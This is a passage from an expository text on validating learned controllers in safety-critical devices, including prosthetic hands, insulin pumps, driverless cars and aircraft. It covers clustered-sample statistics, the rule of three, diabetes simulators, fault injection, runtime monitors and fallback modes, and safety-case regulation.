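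Collecting more data after sale, which the insulin rule already allows the FDA to require, could partly address both complaints. For a prosthesis, the controller could count every command to move during a short daily rest period. This would cost much less than a long clinical trial, but it would miss errors that occur only when the wearer is lifting, reaching or walking.

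## What evidence supports a claim about field performance

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its muscle-controlled hand makes fewer than one false activation per 1,000 hours of rest in ordinary use. It can't test the hand on every future wearer, so it has to argue from a test on some people over some weeks. The argument has five premises, and the test supports the claim only if all of them are true.

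| Premise | Evidence that supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The people and conditions in the test represent those in ordinary use | Broad recruitment, home use without engineers, a record of everyone who dropped out | The participants have intact arms, or the tests take place in a cool, dry room |
| The measured outcome tracks harm | Records of how large each event was and what the wearer was doing | A tiny twitch and a dropped pan count the same |
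| The sample is large enough | Many users, with enough sessions and hours from each | Millions of windows come from a few people |
| The device on sale is the device in the test | Version records and tests of the finished product | The company retrains the model or changes the electrodes after the trial |
| Safeguards catch what the model gets wrong | Tests in which engineers cause faults on purpose | The wrong signal looks normal, so the safeguard doesn't react |

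### People, conditions and outcomes

A larger sample doesn't make the participants more typical. The manufacturer therefore has to list what could change the controller's errors, such as the length of the residual arm, the climate and the wearer's job, and then check that the test covers the full range of each.

Dropouts can bias the results of a home trial even if recruitment was careful. If 30 people start the trial and ten leave because the hand keeps moving by itself, the remaining 20 may have had no unintended movements. The manufacturer should include the hours and events of all 30, up to the day each person left or the trial ended.

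To support a claim about harm, the test also has to record more than a count of errors. For a prosthetic hand, it could log how far the hand moved and whether it was holding something. For insulin delivery, *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a diabetes simulator that reports time in range, time below 70 and below 50 milligrams of glucose per decilitre, and an index of how often and how far glucose falls too low. Two controllers could both keep glucose in range 75% of the time, one with the rest above the range and the other with the rest below it. The second is much more dangerous in the short term, because very low glucose can make someone lose consciousness within hours.

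### Why windows don't count as evidence

A controller that makes 40 decisions a second makes 432 million in 3,000 hours, but these aren't independent tests. Decisions in the same session share one fitting of the socket, and a person's sessions share the same muscles and habits. A claim about future wearers depends on how much wearers differ, and a trial with 20 people samples only 20 wearers, however long it lasts.

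The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are:

ρ = variance between users / (variance between users + variance between sessions of the same user)

If users' average accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each user's sessions vary around that user's average with a standard deviation of 10 points, then the intraclass correlation is ρ = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2.

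When each user contributes m sessions, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent sessions by a factor called the design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

For 20 users with 30 sessions each and a correlation of 0.2 between sessions from the same user, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 600 sessions therefore provide as much information as 600/6.8, or about 88, independent ones. If the controller worked acceptably in 90% of sessions, treating all 600 as independent would give a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, whereas the correct margin is about 6.3.

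The same number of sessions is worth much more if it comes from more people.

| Users | Sessions each | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 24.8 | 24 |
| 20 | 30 | 6.8 | 88 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.8 | 214 |
| 200 | 3 | 1.4 | 429 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 |

With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, extra sessions from the same 20 people could never raise the equivalent number of independent sessions above 20/0.2, or 100. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a cluster is identical and there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them. In a prosthesis trial, this would happen if all of a wearer's sessions went exactly the same way.

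Medical researchers routinely correct for correlated measurements when they plan trials. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies this correction to a trial of electrodes implanted in the brain, with about ten electrodes per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between electrodes in the same patient. The resulting design effect of 2.8 raises the required sample from 32 electrodes per group to 90, or nine patients per group.

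Both examples assume a correlation of 0.2, but a prosthesis study has to measure its own, which requires several later sessions from each person. Odeyemi and Zhang's results varied widely between people, but each person had only one later session, so differences between people can't be separated from differences between days. The formula also assumes that every pair of a user's sessions is equally alike. Sessions on consecutive days may be more alike than sessions in January and July, so a month of daily use can still miss the effect of hot weather.

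### How many hours without an event

Safety claims often concern events that never happened during the test. The estimated rate is then zero, but the true rate is probably higher, so the manufacturer needs an upper limit on it.

Assume that false activations occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is 2.996, so

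λ ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs 3,000 hours of rest without a false activation to show that the false-activation rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Twenty people could provide that in 30 sessions each, with five hours of rest per session.

One event raises the requirement to about 4,740 hours, and two raise it to about 6,300. Before testing starts, the manufacturer has to fix the length of the test and the number of events it will accept. If it restarted the count after every event, it would eventually get 3,000 hours without an event, even from a hand that doesn't meet the target.

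A hand that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its true rate is one false activation per 2,000 hours, half the claimed rate, it has a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing the 3,000-hour test without a false activation. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one per 28,500 hours.

The limit also applies only to the mix of activities in the test. If the wearers sat for 2,900 of the 3,000 hours and walked for 100, the walking hours alone support a limit of 3/100 per hour, or one false activation every 33 hours of walking. A claim about someone who walks all day at work would need a test with more walking.

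Differences between users weaken the limit further. Suppose one wearer in ten has muscles that trigger the hand every 100 hours on average, while the others never have a false activation. The average rate is one per 1,000 hours, so according to the rule of three, a clean test should have a probability of 5%. With 20 randomly chosen wearers who each contribute 150 hours, the actual probability is

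(0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−1.5))^20 ≈ 0.20

The manufacturer would then have a one-in-five chance of appearing to prove a false claim. Testing the same 20 people for years wouldn't reduce that chance below 12% (0.9^20), the probability that none of them is among the susceptible wearers. Testing 100 wearers for 30 hours each would take the same 3,000 hours but reduce the chance to about 7%.

Dividing the hours by the design effect roughly allows for clustering. With a design effect of 6.8, the 3,000 hours count as about 441, and the limit rises from one false activation per 1,000 hours to one per 147. This calculation uses the correlation from ordinary session results, but rare events may cluster more or less. A test with no events can't be used to estimate their correlation, so the estimate has to come from other data.

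### The device that people can buy

The 3,000 hours apply to one version of the device. Suppose the manufacturer updates the classifier twice during the trial, after 1,000 and 2,000 hours, and no version has a false activation. The version that goes on sale has only 1,000 hours of testing, which supports a limit of one false activation per 333 hours. Hours before an update count only if the manufacturer can show that the update couldn't have made false activations more common, for instance because it changed only the battery display.

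For this error, the manufacturer can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recordings, because a resting wearer has nothing to react to until the hand moves by itself. If the manufacturer has stored the raw muscle signals from 3,000 hours of rest, it can run the new classifier on them and count how often the classifier would have started the motor. The recordings must come from the same electrodes and electronics, and the engineers must not have used them to train or tune the new model.

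Recalibration raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because every calibration produces a new model. The manufacturer therefore has to test the whole calibration procedure, including calibrations that wearers make at home in a hurry. If the controller also adapts during use, the test must last long enough for any problems with the adaptation to appear.

Hardware and timing can also change the device. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA recommends stress tests on the final finished device. Its example is a clinical study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a fixed table. A controller that applies the same table more often is a different treatment, and the manufacturer has to consider how the more frequent updates affect the patient. The FDA also notes that a sensor accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control drug delivery. A closed-loop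 controller may act on an odd reading that a nurse could ignore.

### Virtual patients

Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to test on people. Engineers can instead connect the controller to a virtual patient, a set of equations that calculates how the body would respond. The best-known example is the type 1 diabetes simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova.

Kovatchev and colleagues describe the first version, which has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a different set of values for the parameters of one model of glucose and insulin, which has 26 free parameters. The simulation runs in a loop:

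1. The virtual patient eats a meal, and the model calculates how quickly glucose passes through the stomach and gut into the blood.
2. A model of the sensor adds a delay, because the sensor sits under the skin rather than in a blood vessel, and then adds calibration error and noise.
3. The controller under test receives this imperfect reading and calculates a dose.
4. A model of the pump delivers the dose in discrete steps and calculates how slowly the insulin reaches the blood.
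5. The insulin changes how much glucose the liver releases and the tissues absorb, and the loop starts again.

Three virtual patients given the same 75 grams of carbohydrate and five units of insulin had different glucose curves, as real patients would. A small animal study can't cover this much variation.

The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of control strategies for an artificial pancreas. In April it allowed a clinical trial of a controller to begin, with simulation as the only evidence that the controller was safe and effective. The decision meant only that researchers could test the controller in people, which is much weaker than a finding that it works at home. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients, and that simulation can't replace clinical trials.

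In earlier checks against real data, the simulator reproduced the spread of insulin correction factors (how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose) in children and adults, glucose records from children in a clinical trial, and episodes of moderately low glucose that researchers had induced in adults.

These checks missed an important error. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that low glucose was much more frequent in later closed-loop trials than in the virtual patients. The simulator therefore underestimated how often one of the most dangerous outcomes of an insulin overdose occurs. A controller that looked safe in simulation could still have caused low glucose too often in people.

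*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the corrected version. Insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low, and the new model includes this effect. It also includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The team corrected how it generates virtual patients too. For the first version, it had reliable data on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes, and it kept that variation but changed some of the averages. The new version also discards virtual patients with implausible combinations of values.

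Their check of the new insulin effect was fairly weak, because any model in which insulin acted strongly enough would have passed it. They fitted a simpler model with the same effect to data from 32 people with diabetes, up to the point where glucose reached 60 mg/dL, then used it to predict the glucose levels that followed. The simpler model left out the body's hormonal defence against low glucose, so they expected the predictions to be too low, as they turned out to be.

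Dalla Man and colleagues also state that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only. Engineers could simulate a whole day, but the results were unrealistic because the virtual patients' parameters never changed. According to the 2026 review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal gave the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, whereas real people's response to insulin varies during the day. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added this variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. A single day is still short compared with the months over which a patient's illness, weight and habits change.

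### How a simulator earns trust

Engineers judge a simulator for a particular use, and the history of the diabetes simulator shows why. The FDA distinguishes verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares its predictions with data that were not used to build it. The developers should also vary the uncertain parameters to see how much they affect the results. A stricter validation is to reproduce a whole experiment, as Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton did with a randomised clinical trial in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*.

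A controller that learns by trial and error on virtual patients can exploit quirks of the equations that no real body shares. Doing so would raise its score in tests on the same virtual patients, a risk similar to that of in-session testing. According to the FDA, the models used to design and evaluate a controller will generally be different, and the evaluation model may need to include more of the body's responses.

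The 2026 paper *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a controller based partly on reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. It uses ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in Simglucose, an open-source version of the Virginia and Padova simulator. This is a reasonable early step, but the FDA's acceptance of the original simulator doesn't validate the open-source version or the controller. All 20 virtual patients also share one set of equations, so if those equations are wrong, all 20 are wrong in the same way. Adding virtual patients would cover more variation between people but wouldn't correct that error.

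Testing a prosthetic hand in simulation would require a virtual wearer, including a model of how people change their muscle contractions when the hand makes a mistake. That response depends on what the person sees and has learned, and it is harder to model than the movement of glucose through the body.

### Real hardware and deliberate faults

A purely virtual test leaves out the device's electronics. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller and actuator run in real time, and only the patient is simulated. For an insulin system, the computer calculates the patient's glucose and a signal generator converts it into the signal the sensor would receive. The real controller sets a dose, the real pump delivers it into a measuring instrument, and the measurement goes back to the computer. *In Silico Evaluation Platform for Artificial Pancreatic beta-Cell Development* (Dassau, Palerm and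 colleagues, 2009) describes such a platform for the artificial pancreas.

Testing the physical device against a simulation can reveal that a processor is too slow or a pump takes too long to start. But the test equipment also has errors and delays, and the FDA recommends measuring them so that engineers don't blame the device for a delay in the signal generator. A prosthesis manufacturer could run a simpler test by playing recorded muscle signals into the amplifier and watching the motors, though the recording wouldn't respond to what the hand does.

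Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, in simulation or on real hardware. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists examples for insulin systems:

- The sensor stops sending data or has a large calibration error.
- The parts of the system lose contact with each other.
- The user eats without telling the system, or misjudges the carbohydrates in a meal.

To test a prosthetic hand, engineers could lift an electrode, rotate the socket by a centimetre, wet the skin, or ask the wearer to carry a heavy bag. They should choose the size of each disturbance from real data and decide in advance what counts as a pass. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) sets out a test procedure of this kind for artificial pancreas controllers, so that researchers could use the results to support applications for clinical trials.

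Causing faults deliberately can greatly shorten a test. Suppose that, in home data, an electrode lifts off the skin once every ten hours. If engineers lift an electrode 300 times and the hand never moves, the probability of a false activation after each lift is below 3/300, or 1%, by the rule of three. The hand would have fewer than one false activation from this cause per 1,000 hours of use. The test takes a few days, whereas 300 lifts would take about 3,000 hours to occur in home use.

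The calculation works only if the artificial lifts resemble the real ones and come from enough different wearers. The estimate of one lift every ten hours is also uncertain. Above all, the result covers only one cause, and the test can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. Testing with deliberate faults can therefore reduce the need for long home trials but can't replace them.

### Monitors, limits and fallback modes

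A safeguard can make a device acceptable even if its learned model sometimes makes serious mistakes. Suppose a glucose reading jumps from 110 to 250 mg/dL in five minutes because the sensor is faulty. An insulin pump with several layers of protection could respond like this:

1. A runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the device while it operates, finds that glucose can't plausibly rise so fast and rejects the reading.
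2. The learned model calculates a dose from the last valid readings.
3. An output limit estimates how much insulin is still active from earlier doses and reduces the new dose if the total would be too high.
4. If no valid reading arrives for a set time, the pump enters a fallback mode. It delivers insulin at a preset rate and alerts the user.
5. The user checks their glucose another way and replaces the sensor.
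6. Before automatic control resumes, the pump asks what insulin the user has taken in the meantime, so that the output limit doesn't start from a false total.

The FDA recommends this last step for any device that returns to automatic control after the user has delivered treatment.

The output limit narrows what the manufacturer has to prove about the model. Without a limit, the manufacturer would have to show that the model practically never outputs a dangerous dose, whatever readings come before it, and there are far too many sequences of readings to test them all. With a limit, the manufacturer can instead show that the pump always enforces the maximum and that the maximum is safe. The limit may need only a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can check every branch of the code. In another of the FDA's examples, which is equally simple, an automated anaesthesia machine should never deliver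 gas with less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air.

Choosing a safe maximum is harder. Kovatchev and colleagues' virtual patients need between 17.6 and 141.5 units of insulin a day, so a maximum that barely restricts one person could be a serious overdose for another. The limit therefore has to be set for each patient, and if it is set wrong it may not protect them. A limit also does not show that the treatment works, because a pump that never delivered insulin would stay within it. The manufacturer still needs a clinical trial to show that the model controls glucose well within the limits.

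A monitor can also narrow the claim. Suppose the hand's classifier gives a false command to move once every ten hours of rest, and a monitor blocks 99% of these commands. The hand then moves by itself only once per 1,000 hours of rest. But to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, the manufacturer needs to test it on 300 false commands without a miss. Collecting that many in ordinary use takes 3,000 hours of rest. The monitor therefore makes the hand safer but doesn't shorten the test, unless engineers can produce realistic false commands faster than they occur in use.

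### How safeguards fail

A monitor for a prosthetic hand can check whether a signal resembles the training data. With the averages μₖ and the matrix Σ that linear discriminant analysis already uses, it can calculate the squared distance from the current window x to each class:

d² = (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

If even the nearest class is too far away, the monitor stops the motor. This would detect the noise from a broken wire, which resembles no muscle contraction, but not a rotated socket that makes a different contraction produce a familiar pattern, because the distance would be small. The monitor and the classifier depend on the same electrodes, so one fault can cause both to fail. A motion sensor, or a force sensor in the fingers, would provide independent information.

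Some devices also have no fallback state that is always safe. If a powered knee detects a fault while bearing the person's weight, letting the joint swing freely could make them fall. Locking it is safer at that moment but could trip them during the next swing. A powered hand that stops moving is usually harmless, unless it has just closed around a hot pan. Stopping an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after several hours without insulin. The right fallback can therefore depend on what is happening and how long the fault lasts, so the device needs working sensors to choose one even after a sensor has failed.

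Manufacturers often rely on the user to step in when a device fails, but some failures happen too fast for that. A cup dropped from a metre up reaches the floor in less than half a second, so a warning light on the hand wouldn't help. If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise an emergency and intervene, the FDA asks for tests with users to show that this protects them adequately. It adds that tests in real use may be necessary because people's mistakes with automation are hard to predict. It also suggests that training should let users experience failures of the device and its alarms.

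Frequent needless stops can make a good monitor useless. If real faults occur once every 100 hours and the monitor also stops the prosthetic hand needlessly once an hour, only one stop in 101 is justified. The wearer may then learn to override the monitor or stop using the prosthesis.

A monitor can easily interrupt a device needlessly if engineers set its threshold with data from a single session. They might choose a distance from the training data that accepts 99.9% of the windows recorded just after calibration. In later sessions, ordinary contractions lie further from that data, and the monitor rejects many that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Raising the threshold reduces the interruptions but lets more real faults through. A manufacturer that relies on a monitor should therefore measure both missed faults and needless interruptions per hour, in later sessions and with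 the same threshold.

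## Which validation methods carry over to vehicles, aircraft and machines

Driverless cars, autopilots and factory robots can also act on a learned model's output, but validation methods that work for a prosthetic hand don't always work for them. Whether a method transfers depends mainly on the five conditions in this table.

| Condition | Prosthetic hand | Driverless car | Learned flight control | Industrial robot near people |
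|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person correct it in time? | Often, but not after a glass has slipped | Rarely, because nobody is driving | Sometimes, if the pilot notices and has enough height | Sometimes, if the worker sees the movement coming |
| Is there a safe state? | Usually holding still | Usually stopping, but not on a railway crossing | Not in the air, where it has to keep flying | Usually stopping |
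| How rare and severe is the harm? | Errors are common and mostly minor | Deaths are very rare per mile | Crashes are extremely rare and can kill hundreds | Injuries are rare but can be crushing |
| Can anyone identify errors afterwards? | Seldom, because the wearer's intention isn't recorded | Usually, from camera and radar recordings | Usually, from flight data | Usually, if sensors record where people were |
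| Do engineers fit each unit to one user? | Yes | No, a whole fleet runs the same software | No | No, but they set it up for one workplace |

The safest state for a vehicle can change within seconds. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, but it was the wrong one here because the pedestrian was under the car.

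Errors are easier to identify in a car than in a prosthesis, because a car's recordings usually show whether anything was in the way when it braked hard. A defibrillator's stored heart signal similarly shows whether a shock was right. Driverless cars in a fleet share software and don't need recalibrating for each passenger, but they may enter a city that was missing from their training data. The equivalent of a held-out session is therefore a held-out city or season for a car, and a held-out factory for a robot.

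### Offline error and closed-loop driving

An offline driving test compares the model's steering or planned path with what an expert driver did on a recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared models' offline accuracy with how well they drove. They trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gave each one 25 trips through a simulated town. The correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since a lower error should mean more completed trips). They calculated this after leaving out the half of the results with the worst offline scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

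Adding recordings from two cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so the test partly measured whether the model could recover. This fits the theory of compounding errors described earlier.

Two of the models had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large but brief steering error barely changes the average over hours of driving.

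Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer routes with more complicated traffic (*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Codevilla and colleagues' two best offline measures did worse in this harder test.

Aich and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more weight to errors when the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same image, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. The measure correlated at 0.69 with the driving score. However, they optimised its weights, and most of the 82 models were variants of one design, so the result may not hold for other designs. For a small remote-controlled car on a long outdoor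 route, an ordinary error measure tracked the driving score better. The method also gives little weight to errors made with high confidence, which rejection thresholds miss in a prosthesis.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for different driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. Bench2Drive has the model drive 220 short routes in CARLA, among simulated vehicles that do react. The NAVSIM score is

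collision score × road score × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A planned path that causes a collision or leaves the road can therefore score zero, however close it is to the human driver's path.

| Study | Offline measure | Size of correlation with closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
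| Codevilla and colleagues | Left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Aich and colleagues | Left, straight or right | 0.22 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Share of errors that are large relative to the steering angle | 0.64 |
| Aich and colleagues | Share of errors that are large relative to the steering angle | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance from the human driver's path, 7 systems | 0.36 |
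| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score, 8 systems | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that distance from the human path doesn't predict how well a system drives. But with seven systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so their data can't rule out a moderate relationship. There is good reason to expect a weak one, because offline measures often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey).

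The result for the NAVSIM score is more encouraging, although it comes from only eight systems. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly. Like overall accuracy, the closed-loop score combines errors that do different amounts of harm, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean dangerous driving.

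Wang and colleagues also cite research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In that research, lower offline error predicted fewer closed-loop failures within one family of models, but this relationship did not hold between families. The prosthesis studies by Hinson and colleagues and by Hariri and colleagues differed in a similar way.

### Braking for no reason

The closest counterpart of a false activation on the road is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard with nothing in its way. The occupants may be unhurt, but the driver behind has little time to react. Failing to brake for a real obstacle corresponds to a missed action.

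The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests for both errors in its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. In one test for false activation, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) or more. When NHTSA proposed these tests, it acknowledged that they were only a baseline. A car that drove over the steel plate 100 times without braking could still brake on almost 3% of such passes, and the result would not show how it responds to bridges, shadows or oncoming lorries.

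Regulators also investigate after sale. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That is about one complaint for every 1,175 cars, but it isn't an error rate because many drivers never complain and one complaint can cover repeated events. Software updates can introduce the same fault. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking in some of them.

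Reducing false braking can delay or prevent necessary braking. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking out of concern about false alarms. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one of those seconds. A prosthetic hand that waits for several matching decisions in a row before moving also accepts a delay to reduce false activations, but a late grasp is much less dangerous than late braking.

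### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

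A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far it would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. This requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a third figure from the same research organisation, RAND, of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers, but objects that the statistical approximation behind such estimates is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

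Waymo reports that its driverless taxis covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas up to June 2026, which is close to the first of these distances, 275 million miles. But those miles must be free of deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in January 2025. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

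Injuries are more common, so the data can support a comparison.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The published reductions imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The upper 95% limit for a count of three is about 8.8, which is 85% below the human figure, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

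Bias is harder to rule out. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and publishes the data for others to check. It adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and it leaves out motorways. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, which makes its cars look better if the adjustment is too large. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures therefore support claims about driving in these cities, but not in conditions such as those on a snowy mountain pass.

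The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Sudden braking could be one reason. Another could be that even a careful driver can't prevent someone else from hitting the car from behind. The published totals don't separate these explanations.

Waymo also pools miles from many software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few miles for each. A new version could be worse than the average without anyone noticing until it had driven many miles.

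### Scenarios and hazards without a fault

Developers need evidence about a new version before it carries passengers. In scenario-based testing they describe a type of event, such as another car cutting in, and vary its details in simulation and on a test track. If the other car is slower by v, cuts in at a distance d, and the driverless car takes t seconds to react, the braking it needs is

a = v² / [2(d − vt)]

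If a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres a second from 20 metres away and takes half a second to react, it has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is firm but manageable. From 8 metres away it would need 16.7 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve. A fair test therefore needs a rule for deciding which crashes the car should avoid. The earlier UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of a competent and careful human driver for this purpose.

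Scenario tests can also reduce the number of miles a car must be driven in testing. Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles. If a simulated car handles 300,000 realistic cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three gives a crash rate from this cause below one per 100 million miles. Like the test of deliberately lifting an electrode off the skin, this test covers only one cause of failure, but it also depends on an accurate simulation.

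ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a fault. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A camera can work perfectly while the model that uses its images mistakes a cyclist painted on a van for a real one. ISO 21448 calls such a circumstance a triggering condition. For a prosthesis, the equivalent would be a raised arm that makes the device misread its wearer's muscles.

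The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards by varying scenarios and driving on real roads. Even after long testing, they can't be sure they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

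That argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The earlier five-premise argument about a prosthetic hand was a small safety case. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a version, then checks that decision against its crash data.

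### The United Nations rules

International rules for driverless vehicles now centre on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable risk and must have a safety management system. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that this management system must cover the vehicle's whole life, and that the rules require monitoring after deployment and credible testing methods, including simulation and test tracks.

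According to Sidley, the January draft of the rules doesn't set the same performance figure for every vehicle. This allows for different vehicles and roads, but it means the outcome depends on how well an assessor can challenge the manufacturer's argument.

The forum adopted two documents. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Those countries have six months after formal notification to object, so it will probably take effect in early 2027. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China. Countries that voted for it must begin their own adoption process, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until it is made part of national law.

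Older vehicle rules also need changing, since many were written for vehicles with human drivers. By June 2026 expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the new rules but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

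### A simple controller in reserve

Testing alone can't show that a large airliner meets aviation's safety target. Under European and US guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day.

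In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the range of conditions from which a simple backup controller can still save it. If so, the monitor hands control to the backup. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are much simpler than a neural network, instead of proving that the learned controller is safe. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this design.

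Timing is the difficult part. If an aircraft descends at v metres a second, the handover takes t seconds and the backup can pull up with an acceleration of a, the aircraft loses

vt + v² / (2a)

metres of height before it levels off. At 20 metres a second, with half a second for the handover and an upward acceleration of 10 m/s², it loses 30 metres. If the height measurement can be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor has to act at 40 metres or higher. A larger margin is safer, but it also interrupts more approaches that would have been fine.

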